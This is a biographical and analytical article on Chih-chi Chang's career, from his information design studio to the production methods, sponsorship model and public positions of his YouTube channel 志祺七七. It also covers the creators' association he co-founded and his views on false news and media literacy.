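# The career of Chih-chi Chang (張志祺), information designer and host of the YouTube channel 志祺七七

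## From urban planning to an information design business, up to 2018

Chih-chi Chang (張志祺) is a Taiwanese entrepreneur and information designer best known for hosting 志祺七七 (Shasha77), a YouTube channel that explains news and social issues. The channel had more than 960,000 subscribers in March 2022, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's profile *人人都想成為YouTuber?* ("Does everyone want to be a YouTuber?"), and 1.7 million in September 2026, according to the news site SETN. Chang came to YouTube in 2018, after three years in information design, which involves arranging text, pictures and data so that people can understand a complicated matter quickly.

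Chang majored in urban planning. Taiwan FactCheck Center traces his move into design to the Wenlin Yuan (文林苑) case, a planning dispute he came across through his studies.

Wenlin Yuan was an apartment scheme in Taipei's Shilin district. Most of the owners on the site had agreed to let a developer replace their old buildings, but a family named Wang refused. Taiwan's Urban Renewal Act then allowed a developer with enough signatures to proceed over the remaining owners' objections and ask the city government to clear their buildings. On 28 March 2012 the city sent in police, who carried away several hundred protesters, many of them students, and demolition crews, who pulled down the Wangs' houses. Some people thought one family was holding up the new homes of 36 other households, while others thought the city was using its police to hand private property to a builder. A year later Taiwan's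 constitutional court held that parts of the Act's approval procedure were unconstitutional.

The Wenlin Yuan dispute was hard to argue about well because readers needed to know how the Act counted consent, when the city could step in, and what notice the Wangs had received. Little of that fits into a comment under a news story. Chang, who was in his early twenties, followed the discussion on social media. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center, he came away asking how more people could be drawn into discussing social issues, which doesn't show which side he took. He gave this account ten years later, and the business it is meant to explain began three years after the demolition.

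### The founding of 圖文不符 and Simple Info

In 2015, at 25, Chang and three partners started 圖文不符, a name that means roughly "picture and text do not match". Taiwan FactCheck Center's profile describes the firm as a marketing and design brand but does not name the partners.

The name 簡訊設計, in English Simple Info, appears beside 圖文不符 from the beginning. It is also a pun, since 簡訊 is the everyday Taiwanese word for a text message and its two characters separately mean "simple" and "information". The sources differ on how the two names relate. SETN calls them companies, in the plural, that Chang founded with friends after he graduated. Taiwan FactCheck Center mentions only 圖文不符 as the thing he founded and uses 簡訊設計 for the kind of design it did. The studio's own credits are older than either account and probably more reliable. On project pages for work it released in December 2015 and May 2016,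 it listed the director as "圖文不符|簡訊設計" and the client as "Simple info". This looks like one team working under two names, though the credits don't show whether there were one or two registered companies.

The number of founders is uncertain. IdN's *Simple Info Design*, a studio profile in a design magazine, agrees with the other accounts that the studio was formed in April 2015, but counts 25 partners, including strategists, animators, graphic designers, illustrators and web engineers. That figure seems to describe the studio's staff some time after it opened. Four founders fits better with Taiwan FactCheck Center's *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】專訪張志祺* (2022), the transcript of a radio interview in which the presenter said the company had begun with three or four people and Chang did not correct the number.

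IdN also quotes the studio's description of its purpose, "A simple way to tell the public the difficult things", and lists its services in roughly the order a job would follow: strategic planning, structuring the data, copywriting, design, and delivery to an audience. According to the same profile, the studio delivered more than 150 works to over 25 million people in its first two years. That is about six works a month, which is plausible for a team of 25 but would be very demanding for a team of four. The audience figure is larger than the population of Taiwan, so it is more likely to count views than individuals.

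### Illustrated digests and the design awards

The studio became known for its illustrated digests (懶人包, literally "lazy person's packs"), short sets of pictures and text that sum up an event or issue for sharing online. Taiwan FactCheck Center credits 圖文不符 with a large part in developing the form, through careful typesetting and the addition of illustrations.

Chang uses the Japanese cartoon *Jujutsu Kaisen* (咒術迴戰) to explain why people want digests. In it, the sorcerer Gojo Satoru has a technique that floods an opponent's mind with so much information that the opponent cannot move. Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center that modern life does the same to everyone, so people need someone capable to understand the material and filter it for them. He called this a rigid demand, an economics term for something people keep needing whatever its price. Filtering also gives the maker of a digest a good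 deal of power over what readers don't see.

An early example of the form is Simpleinfo's *全臺灣浪費數百到數千億元的稅金,是為什麼呢?* (2015), whose title means "Why does Taiwan waste tens to hundreds of billions of Taiwan dollars in tax?" By the end of the second slide, readers have learned the main point, that the money has gone into a bottomless pit called "mosquito halls" (蚊子館), the popular name for unused public buildings whose main visitors are mosquitoes. The digest then explains what a mosquito hall is and how such buildings come about.

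The designers made the other choices on the project page to keep that reader. They thought the subject "pretty serious", so they drew a small mosquito to lead people through it, and they cut the material into slides to suit the way people read on Facebook. One person managed the project and wrote the copy, another illustrated, and a third did the design. The sum in the title shows the drawback of the method. It works well as an opening, but it is a poor estimate because its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

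The studio's best-documented prize-winner, the animated film *The Mystery of Victim Blaming* (指責受害者), takes the same approach. It began with the dust explosion of June 2015 at a water park near Taipei, where coloured powder caught fire during a music party. iF Design's *The Mystery of Victim Blaming* (2018), the film's entry on the website of a German design award, gives the toll as 484 injured and 15 dead. It attributes the explosion to improper use of the powder and unsafe measures by the operator. The victims received money and medical care, but many people blamed them for going to the party.

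The iF entry covers the powder, the permits and the operator's liability in a single clause, where a news digest would probably have said more. Its main subject is why onlookers would blame the victims instead of those responsible. It explains this with the just-world theory from social psychology, which holds that people want to believe that the world is fair and that everyone gets roughly what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the victim must have done something wrong. The entry ends with the hope that viewers will think twice before they blame a victim.

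The film presents the event, then a puzzle, an explanation and a request. This has an advantage over a plain account of the accident, because viewers can apply the explanation to later disasters. But the film relies on a single theory, and people may have had other reasons for resenting the party-goers, such as the public money spent on their care.

The film took twelve months to make, and the studio released it in 2016. No outside client paid for it. iF Design lists SimpleInfo Design, the studio's name in its award entries, as both client and designer, as does *The Mystery of Victim Blaming*, a page from Red Dot, another German design award. According to Red Dot's credits, Yu-An Wang and Stanley Wang wrote the script, Dyin Li made the artwork, and three animators worked on the film. Chang, whose name Red Dot spells Chih-Chyi Chang, shares a credit for script assistance with Coco Ko, who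 had written the copy for the mosquito digest. The Red Dot jury praised images that are "as simple as they are multilayered" and thought the film made clear how much such blame hurts victims.

A Taiwan FactCheck Center profile says that three works together won several Golden Pin (a Taiwanese design prize) and Red Dot awards: the film on victim blaming, a piece about Chiang Wei-shui (蔣渭水), and the second season of 美感教科書, a project on school textbooks. IdN reports that the film received the Golden Pin Design Mark in visual communication in 2017. The film also received an iF listing in 2018, which the profile doesn't mention. The profile is the only source for the other two works' awards.

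Chiang was a doctor who led opposition to Japanese colonial rule in the 1920s, and the piece about him is titled *你不知道的歷史名人*, "Famous people in history you don't know". Simpleinfo's film from May 2016 has almost the same title, *你不知道的臺灣名人*, and is about Cheng Nan-jung (鄭南榕), a magazine publisher who campaigned for free speech and Taiwan's independence. Cheng set himself on fire on 7 April 1989, when police came to arrest him, and Taiwan now marks the date as Freedom of Speech Day. The team chose him because schools hardly taught his story.

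The biography on the project page is chronological. Cheng attended three universities and left the last without a diploma because he refused to take the compulsory course on Sun Yat-sen's thought. He wrote for opposition magazines, founded his own, and in 1988 published a draft constitution for a Republic of Taiwan, after which the authorities charged him with sedition. The film is built around his last day and goes back from there to what he had given up for freedom of speech. It mixes real settings with passages closer to stream of consciousness. Before both, the designers ask viewers how far they would go for an idea they believe in.

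Telling Cheng's life backwards from its last day leaves little room for doubt about its purpose, but the project page gives two accounts of how the fire started. According to the biography, Cheng set himself alight as he had planned. A note below it gives the view of Li Ao (李敖), a writer who had worked with Cheng on the magazine. Li held that Cheng threw a petrol bomb at the police as they came up and that the building caught fire in the confusion.

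### From client projects to online courses

The credits for the mosquito digest and the two films list no paying client, so the business needed other work to support itself. For a design studio that meant commissions, which Chang came to see as limiting. He said in the Taiwan FactCheck Center interview that design done as a service goes to somebody else, and the studio keeps only part of what is in it. He also said the work doesn't accumulate, "because you are forever doing project services". A client pays once for a digest about its own concerns, and the team starts from nothing for the next client. The studio can earn more only by charging more or hiring more people. Chang began to wonder whether the company could make a product.

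Chang's definition of information design led him to recorded courses. He said the discipline helps people take in information and turn it into knowledge faster. By that standard, a digest succeeds only if readers understand something and can use it, however attractive the layout. Chang concluded that information design and education are fundamentally the same thing, and that a company good at one should be able to sell the other. A recorded course also avoids the problem with commissions, because the team makes it once and can keep selling it with little further work.

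Nothing the studio published about itself in these years shows that its work met the definition's high standard. Its counts of works delivered and people reached measure distribution, and they would be the same whether the audience understood the slides or scrolled past them. The awards are also weak evidence, because a design jury judges the work and cannot test whether viewers understood it.

The first courses did well, according to Chang, and the company later set up a department for them. The most popular one taught information design. In the 2022 interview, he said around 14,000 or 16,000 people had enrolled in it. It had drawn more students than his course on running a YouTube channel, which he attributed to its coming first. He also said it had broken some of the crowdfunding records for online courses at the time, but he didn't name the platform or the amount raised.

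Chang said the YouTube course starts by having students work out what they want from a channel, then covers choosing a name, understanding what the platform's algorithm rewards, and making a programme more enjoyable to watch. He had to learn most of this on the job. When he started the channel in 2018, he had only made animated videos.

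## The channel from 2018 and how an episode is made

Chang launched 志祺七七 in 2018 with a seven-minute video at seven o'clock, seven days a week. The number also suits the channel's name because 祺, the last character of Chang's given name, sounds almost the same as 七, "seven". Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center that a YouTube channel's name should normally combine a person and a subject, as in the language channel 阿滴英文 (the YouTuber 阿滴 plus "English"). By that pattern, his would have been 志祺社會時事, roughly "Chih-chi on Social Affairs and News", which he thought sounded awful.

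By his own account, Chang wasn't watching YouTube seriously when he started the channel, and he made videos that didn't fit the platform's culture. In early 2022, nearly four years after the launch, a presenter interviewing him said the channel had released more than 1,700 videos. *YouTube頻道命名和主題都暗藏學問?* (2022), an article about the interview from the foundation that produced it, 台灣事實查核教育基金會, gives more than 1,800. Both counts exceed what the channel's format of one video a day required, which would be about 1,460 over four full years.

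### Models and a deliberately plain look

Chang's two main models were Vox, an American news site known for videos that explain the background to an issue, and Philip DeFranco, an American YouTuber who talks viewers through the news. He also watched John Oliver, a comedian who spends long stretches of his weekly show on a single subject, and later Project Nightfall, a channel he liked for its short videos on current affairs. He once asked YouTube who else in the world made programmes like his and found only a few worth learning from.

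Few people in Taiwan covered current affairs on YouTube when Chang started, so he took only ideas about presentation from local channels. The channels he named were 啾啾鞋, 老高, 阿滴, 林辰 and Taiwan Bar (臺灣吧), which makes humorous educational animations.

Chang told his team to watch Vox but ruled out copying it because it cost too much to make. He gave no figure, but Taiwan Bar's co-founder 蕭宇辰 told Taiwan FactCheck Center that a three-minute animation has a basic cost of NT$300,000, which even ten million views would hardly recover. At that rate, a seven-minute animation every day would cost NT$700,000 a day, or about NT$255 million a year. To break even on YouTube's payments alone, the channel would need more than 23 million views a day, about one for every person in Taiwan. This is only a rough comparison, because Vox doesn't animate everything and Chang's company had its own animators. Still,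 the channel needed a new video every evening, and the studio had spent twelve months on its film about victim blaming.

The channel therefore has a plain look, which Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center is deliberate. When people ask why he leaves something ugly in a video, he says the team wants it that way, because only a plain video fits the budget for daily release. The team had also noticed that few YouTubers simply talked calmly to the camera, and it chose that over a more dramatic style, partly because some advertisers wanted it.

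This plainness is a drawback for a channel that sets out to explain things. When a subject involves a complicated change, the episodes mostly use text cards or a simple diagram, although the company's animators could show the change with moving arrows. Chang said that with more money he would add more animation and interviews. He also still wanted to make short documentaries in the style of Vox, perhaps one or two a year, on subjects such as Taiwan's cram schools and the women in its breakfast shops who call their male customers handsome.

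### From topic to closing question

An episode begins with an argument about whether to make it. Chang said the question the team discusses most is "Is this really worth talking about?", and that members often object that a proposed topic is boring. The team usually drops a topic if nobody can find anything in it to discuss. Chang said many episodes could never earn money, but the team makes them because it thinks the subjects are important. It also won't fill a week with episodes about China, even though they do well.

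The planners, who come from fields including science, sociology and philosophy, then develop the topic. Each suggests subjects and writes outlines based on their background. By 2022, Chang commented mainly on an episode's viewpoint and otherwise left the content to his staff. The team sets out the production stages in a spreadsheet, which he said saves a good deal of work when the editors take over.

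The script divides the subject into parts of about 90 seconds, so a seven-minute episode has four or five. Each part opens by telling viewers what it will discuss and closes by pointing out what they still don't know, which the next part takes up. Chang's term for such a prompt is 問題意識, translated here as "driving question", meaning a question raised to keep viewers watching for the answer. He said entertainment videos work the same way. A game show makes people wonder who will win, and a comedy makes them wonder what funny thing will happen next.

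The method gives viewers a reason to keep watching. It also helps them follow a complicated subject, because they always know what the current part is for. Its weakness is that the writers choose the questions, so even an important point has no natural place in the script if it answers none of them.

Many episodes also present a dispute in the order it developed. Chang described starting with the first opinions to appear, then adding later information, the new opinions it produced and how those conflicted with the old ones. This lets viewers see why people changed their minds, which a list of arguments for and against would not show.

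The episode ends with a multiple-choice question, and viewers pick the answer closest to their own view. By then they may have heard the team's opinion, which Chang doesn't try to hide. He compared running the channel to running a discussion group that draws on its audience's knowledge. He also said that comments on its referendum videos came fairly close to the eventual results. He gave no numbers, however, and commenters are self-selected. Chang himself observed that people with extreme politics are a minority who post more than others, so any match with a national vote could be partly luck.

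### Three principles and what they can miss

Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center that the channel has three principles: truthfulness (真實), plurality (多元) and speaking out (發聲). The team puts these ahead of sounding objective. Truthfulness means tracing claims to credible material, listing the sources and correcting mistakes. Plurality applies to the range of subjects and to the opinions within an episode, and speaking out allows the team to add its own opinions. The last two principles can conflict, because the team selects and summarises opposing views while also putting forward its own.

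Chang admitted that he couldn't promise the content was completely true. He called himself a second-hand transmitter of information (資訊的二手傳遞者) rather than a journalist, because his team can't gather information first-hand. He argued that nobody would speak if everyone had to be sure of the truth first.

He is right that a daily programme can't independently verify everything it repeats. But a team that does no reporting can still leave out a claim that rests on one weak source, or tell viewers that nobody has confirmed it. And although the team's information is "second-hand", an episode may reach many more people than the news reports behind it.

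The channel guards against errors mainly by listing its sources and keeping a mailbox for corrections. These work well for mistakes that people outside the team can spot. If a script gives the wrong year or misstates a study's findings, a viewer can check the source and write in. An audience of hundreds of thousands will often include someone who knows the subject better than the planners do.

The same safeguards are much weaker when the source itself is wrong. In October 2022 Taiwan FactCheck Center interviewed 張嘉玲, who studies social media, about reporters copying posts without checking them. Other users share the resulting articles and television talk shows may discuss them, which makes an unverified post look like established news. An episode could cite several of these articles and seem well sourced even though they all go back to the same post. A viewer who checked the source list would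 find that the script matched it. To find the mistake, someone would have to call a person involved or read the original document, and Chang said his team generally couldn't take on that kind of work.

Viewers can't use source lists to find facts that no outlet has reported. People who watch an episode before it is corrected may never see the amended version.

Chang said the channel doesn't follow events very quickly, partly so that different views have time to emerge and viewers can compare them with their first impressions. Waiting also gives other people time to disprove early reports. The channel sometimes gathers its own testimony. Chang was particularly pleased with an episode on the 小玉 face-swapping case, a scandal over pornographic deepfakes, because many people had agreed to speak on the channel and the episode showed how those involved felt.

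When viewers accuse an episode of bias, the team checks whether they are right and remakes the episode if necessary. Chang couldn't name an example when the presenter asked, but he thought this had happened with at most three episodes, fewer than one in 500 of the videos released by then. He said the trouble was usually that viewers had come with a clear question and the script had answered a different one, so this proportion is not an error rate. He didn't say how many factual corrections the mailbox had produced, which would be a better measure of accuracy.

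### Why episodes doubled in length

By March 2022 the seven-minute videos had grown to between 13 and 15 minutes. Chang gave two reasons. The commercial one was that YouTube's recommendation system favours videos that keep viewers on the platform longer and produce more interaction, which the team had learned from experience and from talking to YouTube. Chang said the company couldn't give an exact formula because it uses AI to judge and adjust the system, but that longer viewing and more interaction were clearly its goals.

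His other reason was that seven minutes had forced the team to cut too much. Some subjects were hard to explain even in more than ten minutes, so the team had to spread them over two or three episodes. He felt this more strongly as the audience grew. He said the larger audience brought more social responsibility and pressure, and the channel could no longer simplify things so much.

Both reasons favour longer videos, so the change in length can't show which mattered more. The team could have met the duty to explain fully by splitting more subjects into two seven-minute episodes, or by letting the length vary widely with the difficulty of the subject. A standard length of 13 to 15 minutes looks more like a decision about the format, in which the recommendation system probably mattered a good deal. The wish to explain fully could still have been sincere, since the extra time does leave room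 for objections and background. The longer format also meant much more work, because at seven episodes a week the team went from making 49 minutes of finished video to making between 91 and 105.

The channel also uses driving questions to keep people watching and ends episodes with a multiple-choice question to invite comments. Chang values both as aids to discussion, and both help the videos get recommended whether or not viewers learn anything.

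Chang still counted seven episodes a week in the 2022 interview, but the schedule may have changed since. Rephonic's *志祺七七-Podcast*, a directory listing from March 2026, says the podcast edition comes out Monday to Friday at 7 pm. This is only a weak guide to the YouTube channel's schedule, because in reviews on the same page from about a year earlier, listeners complained that the podcast had stopped, and one promised to keep following the team on YouTube.

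### The Hong Kong extradition episode

The team prefers slow news but could release an episode quickly, as it did with the channel's second most-watched video in 2022, *為何逃犯條例讓百萬香港人走上街頭?* ("Why did the extradition bill bring a million Hong Kong people onto the streets?"). The bill, which the Hong Kong government proposed in early 2019, would have allowed the transfer of fugitives to mainland China (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). On 9 June 2019 the Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition of campaign groups, led a march against the bill and said that more than a million people had taken part.

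Chang said that viewers often write to the channel to suggest topics, and that many people from Hong Kong had written early on to warn that the bill was serious. The team spent a long time preparing and had nearly finished when the protest took place. It released the video around noon or in the evening of the next day, which would have been 10 June if Chang meant the march in the title.

This order of work explains the speed. The team could research the bill, its supporters' case and its opponents' fears before the march, and had to wait only for news of the march itself. The letters from Hong Kong, which came from people the bill would affect, had also helped the team decide whether the topic was worth discussing.

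Chang believed the video became most people's main source of information on the subject. Its place in the channel's ranking shows that it reached a large audience, but he did not compare it with other sources, and Taiwanese news outlets were also covering the protests.

The title also illustrates the risk in second-hand information. "A million" was the organisers' count (Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, 2021), and estimates of crowds in Hong Kong differed greatly that summer. For a march on 7 July, Hong Kong Free Press reported 230,000 people according to the organisers and 56,000 according to the police. Viewers who checked a source list under the video could learn where the million came from, but others would see the figure without knowing who had counted.

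### The most-watched subjects

Chang named four kinds of subject that drew the most views in 2022. He put international affairs first, especially Taiwan's relations with China, the rivalry between China and the United States, and the war in Ukraine. Psychology came second, including depression and less familiar experiences that many viewers recognised in themselves. The third was nostalgia, which the channel covers in its series 時代的眼淚 ("Tears of the Era"), about things that have disappeared, such as internet cafés and the early Taiwanese web portal 蕃薯藤. The last was YouTube itself, with videos on quarrels between creators, scandals and changes to the platform's rules.

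The most popular video, *詹家姐妹落敗,網友為何一片叫好?*, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It is about why internet users cheered when the Chan sisters, a Taiwanese tennis pair, lost. It had more than two million views by the time of the interview, and Chang said its success had surprised everyone on the team. He wondered whether people really disliked the sisters that much. Like the title of the Hong Kong video, its title is a question about why a crowd of people reacted as they did to an event viewers have already heard about.

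## The company, its income and the creators' association, 2018 to 2022

By early 2022 Chang's company had about 50 people, up from three or four at the start, according to the presenter who interviewed him for Taiwan FactCheck Center. The figure of 25 in IdN's profile probably dates from around 2017. The 50 staff worked on other things besides the channel.

Chang said the company had first divided its staff by function and later by product. Dividing by function puts designers and writers in separate departments, and each job passes between them. Dividing by product gives each unit its own staff and one service to look after. Chang listed units for social media, children's education, online courses, interactive web pages and YouTube, along with an operations department.

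He gave no reason for the change, but running a daily channel would be a good one. Planners and editors who work only on the channel don't have to keep deciding whether a client's urgent job or the evening's episode comes first, as a design department serving the whole company does. Separate units also make it easier to see what each product costs and earns, which mattered more once the company had begun selling courses as well as doing client work.

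The drawback is that specialists can end up without colleagues who do the same job. With fifty people in six units, the average unit has about eight, and may need only one editor. Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center that a company's only editor will find it hard to improve, so editors should work together and push each other. He thought the same of planners, except for exceptionally good ones. He advised YouTubers who couldn't give their staff such colleagues to consider outsourcing everything, because managing people takes time away from making videos. In his own firm, the YouTube unit had seven episodes a week to finish, so it was probably the easiest place to keep several editors working together.

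### Selling a predictable audience

Chang called online courses one of the company's important sources of income, but gave no revenue figures for them or for the channel. The channel mostly sells sponsored segments, which are advertisements of about one minute that Chang reads during an episode on another subject. For each segment, the team writes a script of around 200 Chinese characters and edits the client's footage to match.

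The company did advertising work before the channel existed, which helped it find sponsors. Chang recalled someone in the industry telling him about an urgent advertisement and asking whether the channel would run it. He said that by 2022 clients came to the team unsolicited.

Chang told Taiwan FactCheck Center that he would rather have every episode reach 120,000 views than have two in a month reach 500,000. He hoped to raise the steady figure gradually to 200,000. His preference doesn't necessarily mean a smaller audience. Thirty episodes at 120,000 views make 3.6 million a month. Two hits would bring in one million, so the other 28 episodes would have to average about 93,000 to match that total. (These sums and the ones below are illustrations, not Chang's own.)

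A sponsor usually buys a place in a single episode, so the two months would differ greatly for sponsors even if total views were equal. In the steady month, each of the 30 episodes gets 120,000 views. In the other month, two sponsors get far more than that and 28 get about 23 per cent fewer, and nobody can tell beforehand which two those will be.

Chang said that he charged a low price, guaranteed 120,000 views and charged nothing for any views beyond that. He didn't name the price, but suppose it was NT$1 for each promised view. A sponsor would pay NT$120,000, and if the episode reached 150,000 views, the cost would fall to NT$0.80 a view. A sponsor who paid NT$500,000 for a promised 500,000 views and got only 120,000 would spend more than NT$4 a view. Chang didn't say what the channel owed a client when an episode fell short, so it is unclear whether the promise was a real guarantee.

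Extra views are also worth less to a sponsor than their number suggests. A sponsored segment in the Chan sisters video would have received nearly 1.9 million views beyond the 120,000, but many of those viewers may have come for a quarrel about tennis and had little in common with the channel's usual audience. Others would have watched months later, after a short promotion had ended. A sensible client would welcome the extra views but wouldn't pay much for the chance of getting them.

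With a sponsored segment, the client and the channel also avoid arguing over creative ideas, because they only have to agree on a short script about the product. If a campaign depends on a video becoming a hit, they have to agree on an idea that might produce one, and the client will feel cheated if it fails. Chang said the sponsored segments took little effort to settle and made the team much more efficient. He thought most success was due to luck, but that people could improve their chances by working on what they could control.

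Not everyone who views an episode will see the advertisement in it. The segment comes partway through and Chang announces it, so some viewers will already have left and others will skip ahead. The channel's driving questions help commercially, because viewers still waiting for an answer are more likely to stay through the advertisement.

Promising sponsors the same audience every time also makes episodes on obscure subjects expensive, unless they run without a sponsor. Chang said the team made them anyway. He told Taiwan FactCheck Center that there were better investments for the money he had put into the channel, and that even speculating in cryptocurrency might be more enjoyable.

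### Rules for sponsors

Chang did not object to paid content as long as the channel labelled all of it. 台灣事實查核教育基金會 describes three forms of disclosure: a label saying the video contains paid promotion, the sponsor's name in the description, and a spoken notice before the advertisement.

Before accepting a client, the team asks whether the advertising copy deceives people, whether the product is reasonable, and then whether it suits the audience. Chang said that anyone with a choice of clients will turn many away, partly because a team has only so many people. The rules were therefore fairly easy to keep in 2022, when clients were coming to him, but would be harder to keep in a year with few offers.

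The channel allowed advertising in episodes on any subject. The presenter asked Chang about the product-placement label on its episodes about imported pork and beef from animals raised on ractopamine, a feed additive that has caused long political disputes in Taiwan. Chang said the label was there because of a one-minute advertisement in the middle, which he compared to a commercial break on a news channel. But viewers can't tell from the label alone whether a sponsor paid for one minute or for the whole subject, so they have to read the description or wait for the spoken notice.

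Chang didn't much like making a whole episode to serve a product. But when the presenter asked whether the government could buy an episode about the benefits of ractopamine beef, he didn't rule it out, provided the episode included enough of the opposing case and the team's own opinion. He said a client who couldn't accept that shouldn't buy the episode. The team usually also interviewed opponents about what was wrong with the client's argument, he said. He thought the channel had probably made episodes on these terms but didn't name one.

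Paying for an episode, even a balanced one, still gives a client influence over what the channel covers. The client's subject takes one of seven weekly episodes, perhaps in place of something the planners thought more important. Attention may be all the client wants. A ministry with an unpopular policy could gain a good deal if a trusted host presented the policy as a question with two respectable sides. Chang was aware of the danger, and said that clients of all kinds, not just governments, sometimes hide their real purpose very well.

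Chang's rules limit sponsors' influence over what an episode says reasonably well. Interviewing opponents is a stricter standard than the channel applies to most of its work, which relies on other people's reporting, and disclosure lets viewers decide how much to discount what they hear. The rules do much less to limit sponsors' influence over the choice of subject. To address that, the team would have to ask whether it would have made the episode without the money, and Chang didn't mention such a test. The problem is milder with one-minute segments, because the sponsor is buying time in an episode about something else.

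### Creator or entrepreneur

Chang encourages other YouTubers to decide early whether they want to be creators or entrepreneurs. He told Taiwan FactCheck Center that a creator thinks mostly about the programme and works on hosting, speaking and being funny, while an entrepreneur thinks about how to turn the videos into a stable business that earns more over the years. He advised people who really wanted to create to find a good entrepreneur to work with, because on their own they might earn a lot but be exhausted.

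He considered himself an entrepreneur. He said he did hardly any creative work, had handed over all the content and was just "a script-reading machine" (讀稿機). He enjoyed meeting very capable people and getting something to work when nobody had been sure at first what it was.

This was an exaggeration, because Chang had also told Taiwan FactCheck Center that he still commented on an episode's viewpoint, which gives him considerable power on an opinion channel. A few episodes also draw on his own experience, but much of what he says on camera began with the planners.

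A statement in an episode, even one that begins with "I", is therefore the team's work and isn't by itself evidence of what Chang thinks. Interviews and posts under his own name are better evidence. He still shares responsibility for what the channel publishes, because he founded it, can object to an episode's viewpoint and agrees to read the script.

### The creators' association

In 2020 Chang and 阿滴 (real name 都省瑞) founded the creators' association (台灣新媒體影音創作者協會) for full-time online video creators in Taiwan. Chang didn't like the words "new media" in its name, but kept them because people would search for them.

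YouTubers mostly work alone and have little contact with each other. Chang said that more people brought small and medium-sized creators together when YouTube was first investing in Taiwan. He had seen creators learn a great deal at these gatherings, where they discussed ideas and then went on to make the videos. As the number of creators grew, nobody could gather them all any more, and newcomers missed out on what earlier creators had learned, which Chang called an information gap.

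His other reason was commercial. New creators bring new viewers to a platform, and new viewers bring advertisers. If newcomers can't make a living, the whole platform may start to shrink, including its successful channels. Chang described the association as preparation for the founders' own position three years later. His company had a particular interest in this because it relied on sponsors coming to it unprompted.

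Applicants to the association had to be full-time YouTubers with at least 10,000 subscribers and a recommendation through 阿滴 or an existing member. They also needed a minimum number of viewing hours, which Chang called hard to reach but didn't specify. He said the association was still on trial and wanted to keep out people who were merely curious. It had just over 300 members in early 2022, and he hoped to expand it to 600 or 1,000. Podcasters had also joined, and people who made short videos for Douyin (抖音) were working with it.

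Much of the association's help was with running a business. Many YouTubers start at university and know almost nothing about business, so the association explained how to set up a company and file taxes legally before the tax office contacted them. Taiwan FactCheck Center also mentions legal help. When YouTube introduced Shorts, its short-video format, members could learn how to make them and whose were worth studying. Chang's team shared its production process, a list of good contractors, and advice on when to hire staff and when to outsource. Although this helped possible competitors, Chang argued that better programmes across the industry would please viewers and attract more clients.

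The association also held an annual meeting, where it discussed the different stages of a YouTuber's career. It told creators that a million subscribers is very hard to reach, and that they would be miserable if they treated it as their only measure of success. It pointed to people who had chosen other goals and were doing well.

The association's rules were in some tension with its purpose, because it turned away people with a few thousand subscribers and no friends in the business, for whom the information gap was probably widest. Chang argued that its services were for full-time YouTubers and would mean little to anyone else. That is fair for company tax, but less so for advice on equipment or planning a programme, which beginners need most. He did urge young people to come to the annual meeting and get to know others there, but did not say whether they had to be members.

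When the presenter asked about his next step, Chang first mentioned improving the association. He also planned to invest in new YouTubers and in large programmes by established ones, and to advise them on accounts and running an organisation. If any of them belonged to the association, he would have a financial stake in members it was advising.

### Growth towards one million subscribers

When Chang gave these interviews, his own channel was close to the subscriber count the association warned its members about. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's articles, it had more than 960,000 subscribers in March 2022 and 980,000 by the end of that month. The team was discussing a documentary about how the channel had reached that size. Chang wanted to go back through the team's old discussions to see whether its thinking had changed, and to find out whether anyone had expected the channel to fail.

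At nearly 20,000 new subscribers a month, the channel would have passed one million around the end of April 2022, but this estimate is based on only a few weeks' growth. National Education Radio (國立教育廣播電臺) still introduced Chang as about to reach a million subscribers in November 2022, but it was broadcasting the interview from the spring. SETN reported 1.7 million subscribers in September 2026, which implies average growth of about 13,000 a month from the end of March 2022, slower than in March 2022 itself.

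Reaching one million subscribers would in itself have made little difference to sponsors, who would benefit from a new subscriber only if that person watched the episodes. Chang promised sponsors 120,000 views, or about one for every eight subscribers the channel had in March 2022.

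## Public positions and press coverage, 2022 to 2026

One of the first things Chang made for the channel was 假新聞的逆襲 (roughly "Fake News Strikes Back"), a series on false news. He told Taiwan FactCheck Center in 2022 that he made it because he felt like a victim himself. Relatives repeated false stories over family meals, former schoolmates posted them in group chats, and people doubted him when he objected. He assumed others like him had the same trouble.

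### Why relatives forward false messages

Chang distinguishes people who invent false stories from people who pass them on by mistake. He was annoyed with the inventors but had little to suggest about them. His advice is about the others, who he thinks usually forward a message because they are worried about the person they send it to. Correcting the claim doesn't remove a relative's wish to show concern, so the relative will soon send something else. Chang suggests seeing these relatives often. He said that once he has eaten and talked with them, they don't need to send him a pile of messages to show their affection, and that this had worked well in his own family.

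He also thinks that forwarding false messages is a habit, and that people give up such habits only after a serious setback or out of love. His example was an older parent who opposes same-sex marriage but comes to support it on learning that their own child is gay, because they want the child to be happy. Chang concluded that people who want to change their parents' values must first be on good terms with them, because nobody listens to a person they associate with bad feelings. He hadn't sent his own series to his relatives, preferring to leave it online as a tool for anyone who needed it.

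The marriage example is about values, and a child's happiness is a good reason for a parent to reconsider them, but it doesn't show whether a message about a vaccine is true. Affection can make people willing to hear a correction, but it also makes them trust false messages from people they love, which helps those messages spread through family chats.

The presenter, 黃兆徽, replied that the latest research supported Chang's view, and that conversation between friends works far better than an official denial. She didn't name a study. Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard tested part of the idea in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (2023), an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India. They studied corrections from other users of a private messaging app, where fact-checkers can't see messages. These corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, and adding a source usually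 made little difference.

That supports Chang's view that ordinary people can do what fact-checkers can't. But it also suggests that he gives up on correction too easily, since a short reply in the chat helped somewhat even without shared meals. The experiment measured what people believed, not whether relatives who get more company forward fewer messages. Chang offered only his own family as evidence that they do.

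### Media literacy as waiting

When 黃兆徽 asked which part of media literacy Taiwanese people most lacked, Chang objected to the word "lack". He called media literacy a habit of stopping, looking and listening (停看聽, a slogan from Taiwan's railway crossings). He said people should get used to the idea that they are often fooled and that a story may have another side. They can then wait for other views to appear, as the channel does with its slow coverage.

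Chang doubted that anyone learns this from repeated warnings or a list of steps for spotting fake news. He thought people learn it by watching a subject discussed properly, with the disagreements and contradictions left in, and he hoped the channel's episodes would serve as examples. He said he hadn't been a sceptical child, but became sceptical through making the channel and running a business, where he heard a lot of people bluff.

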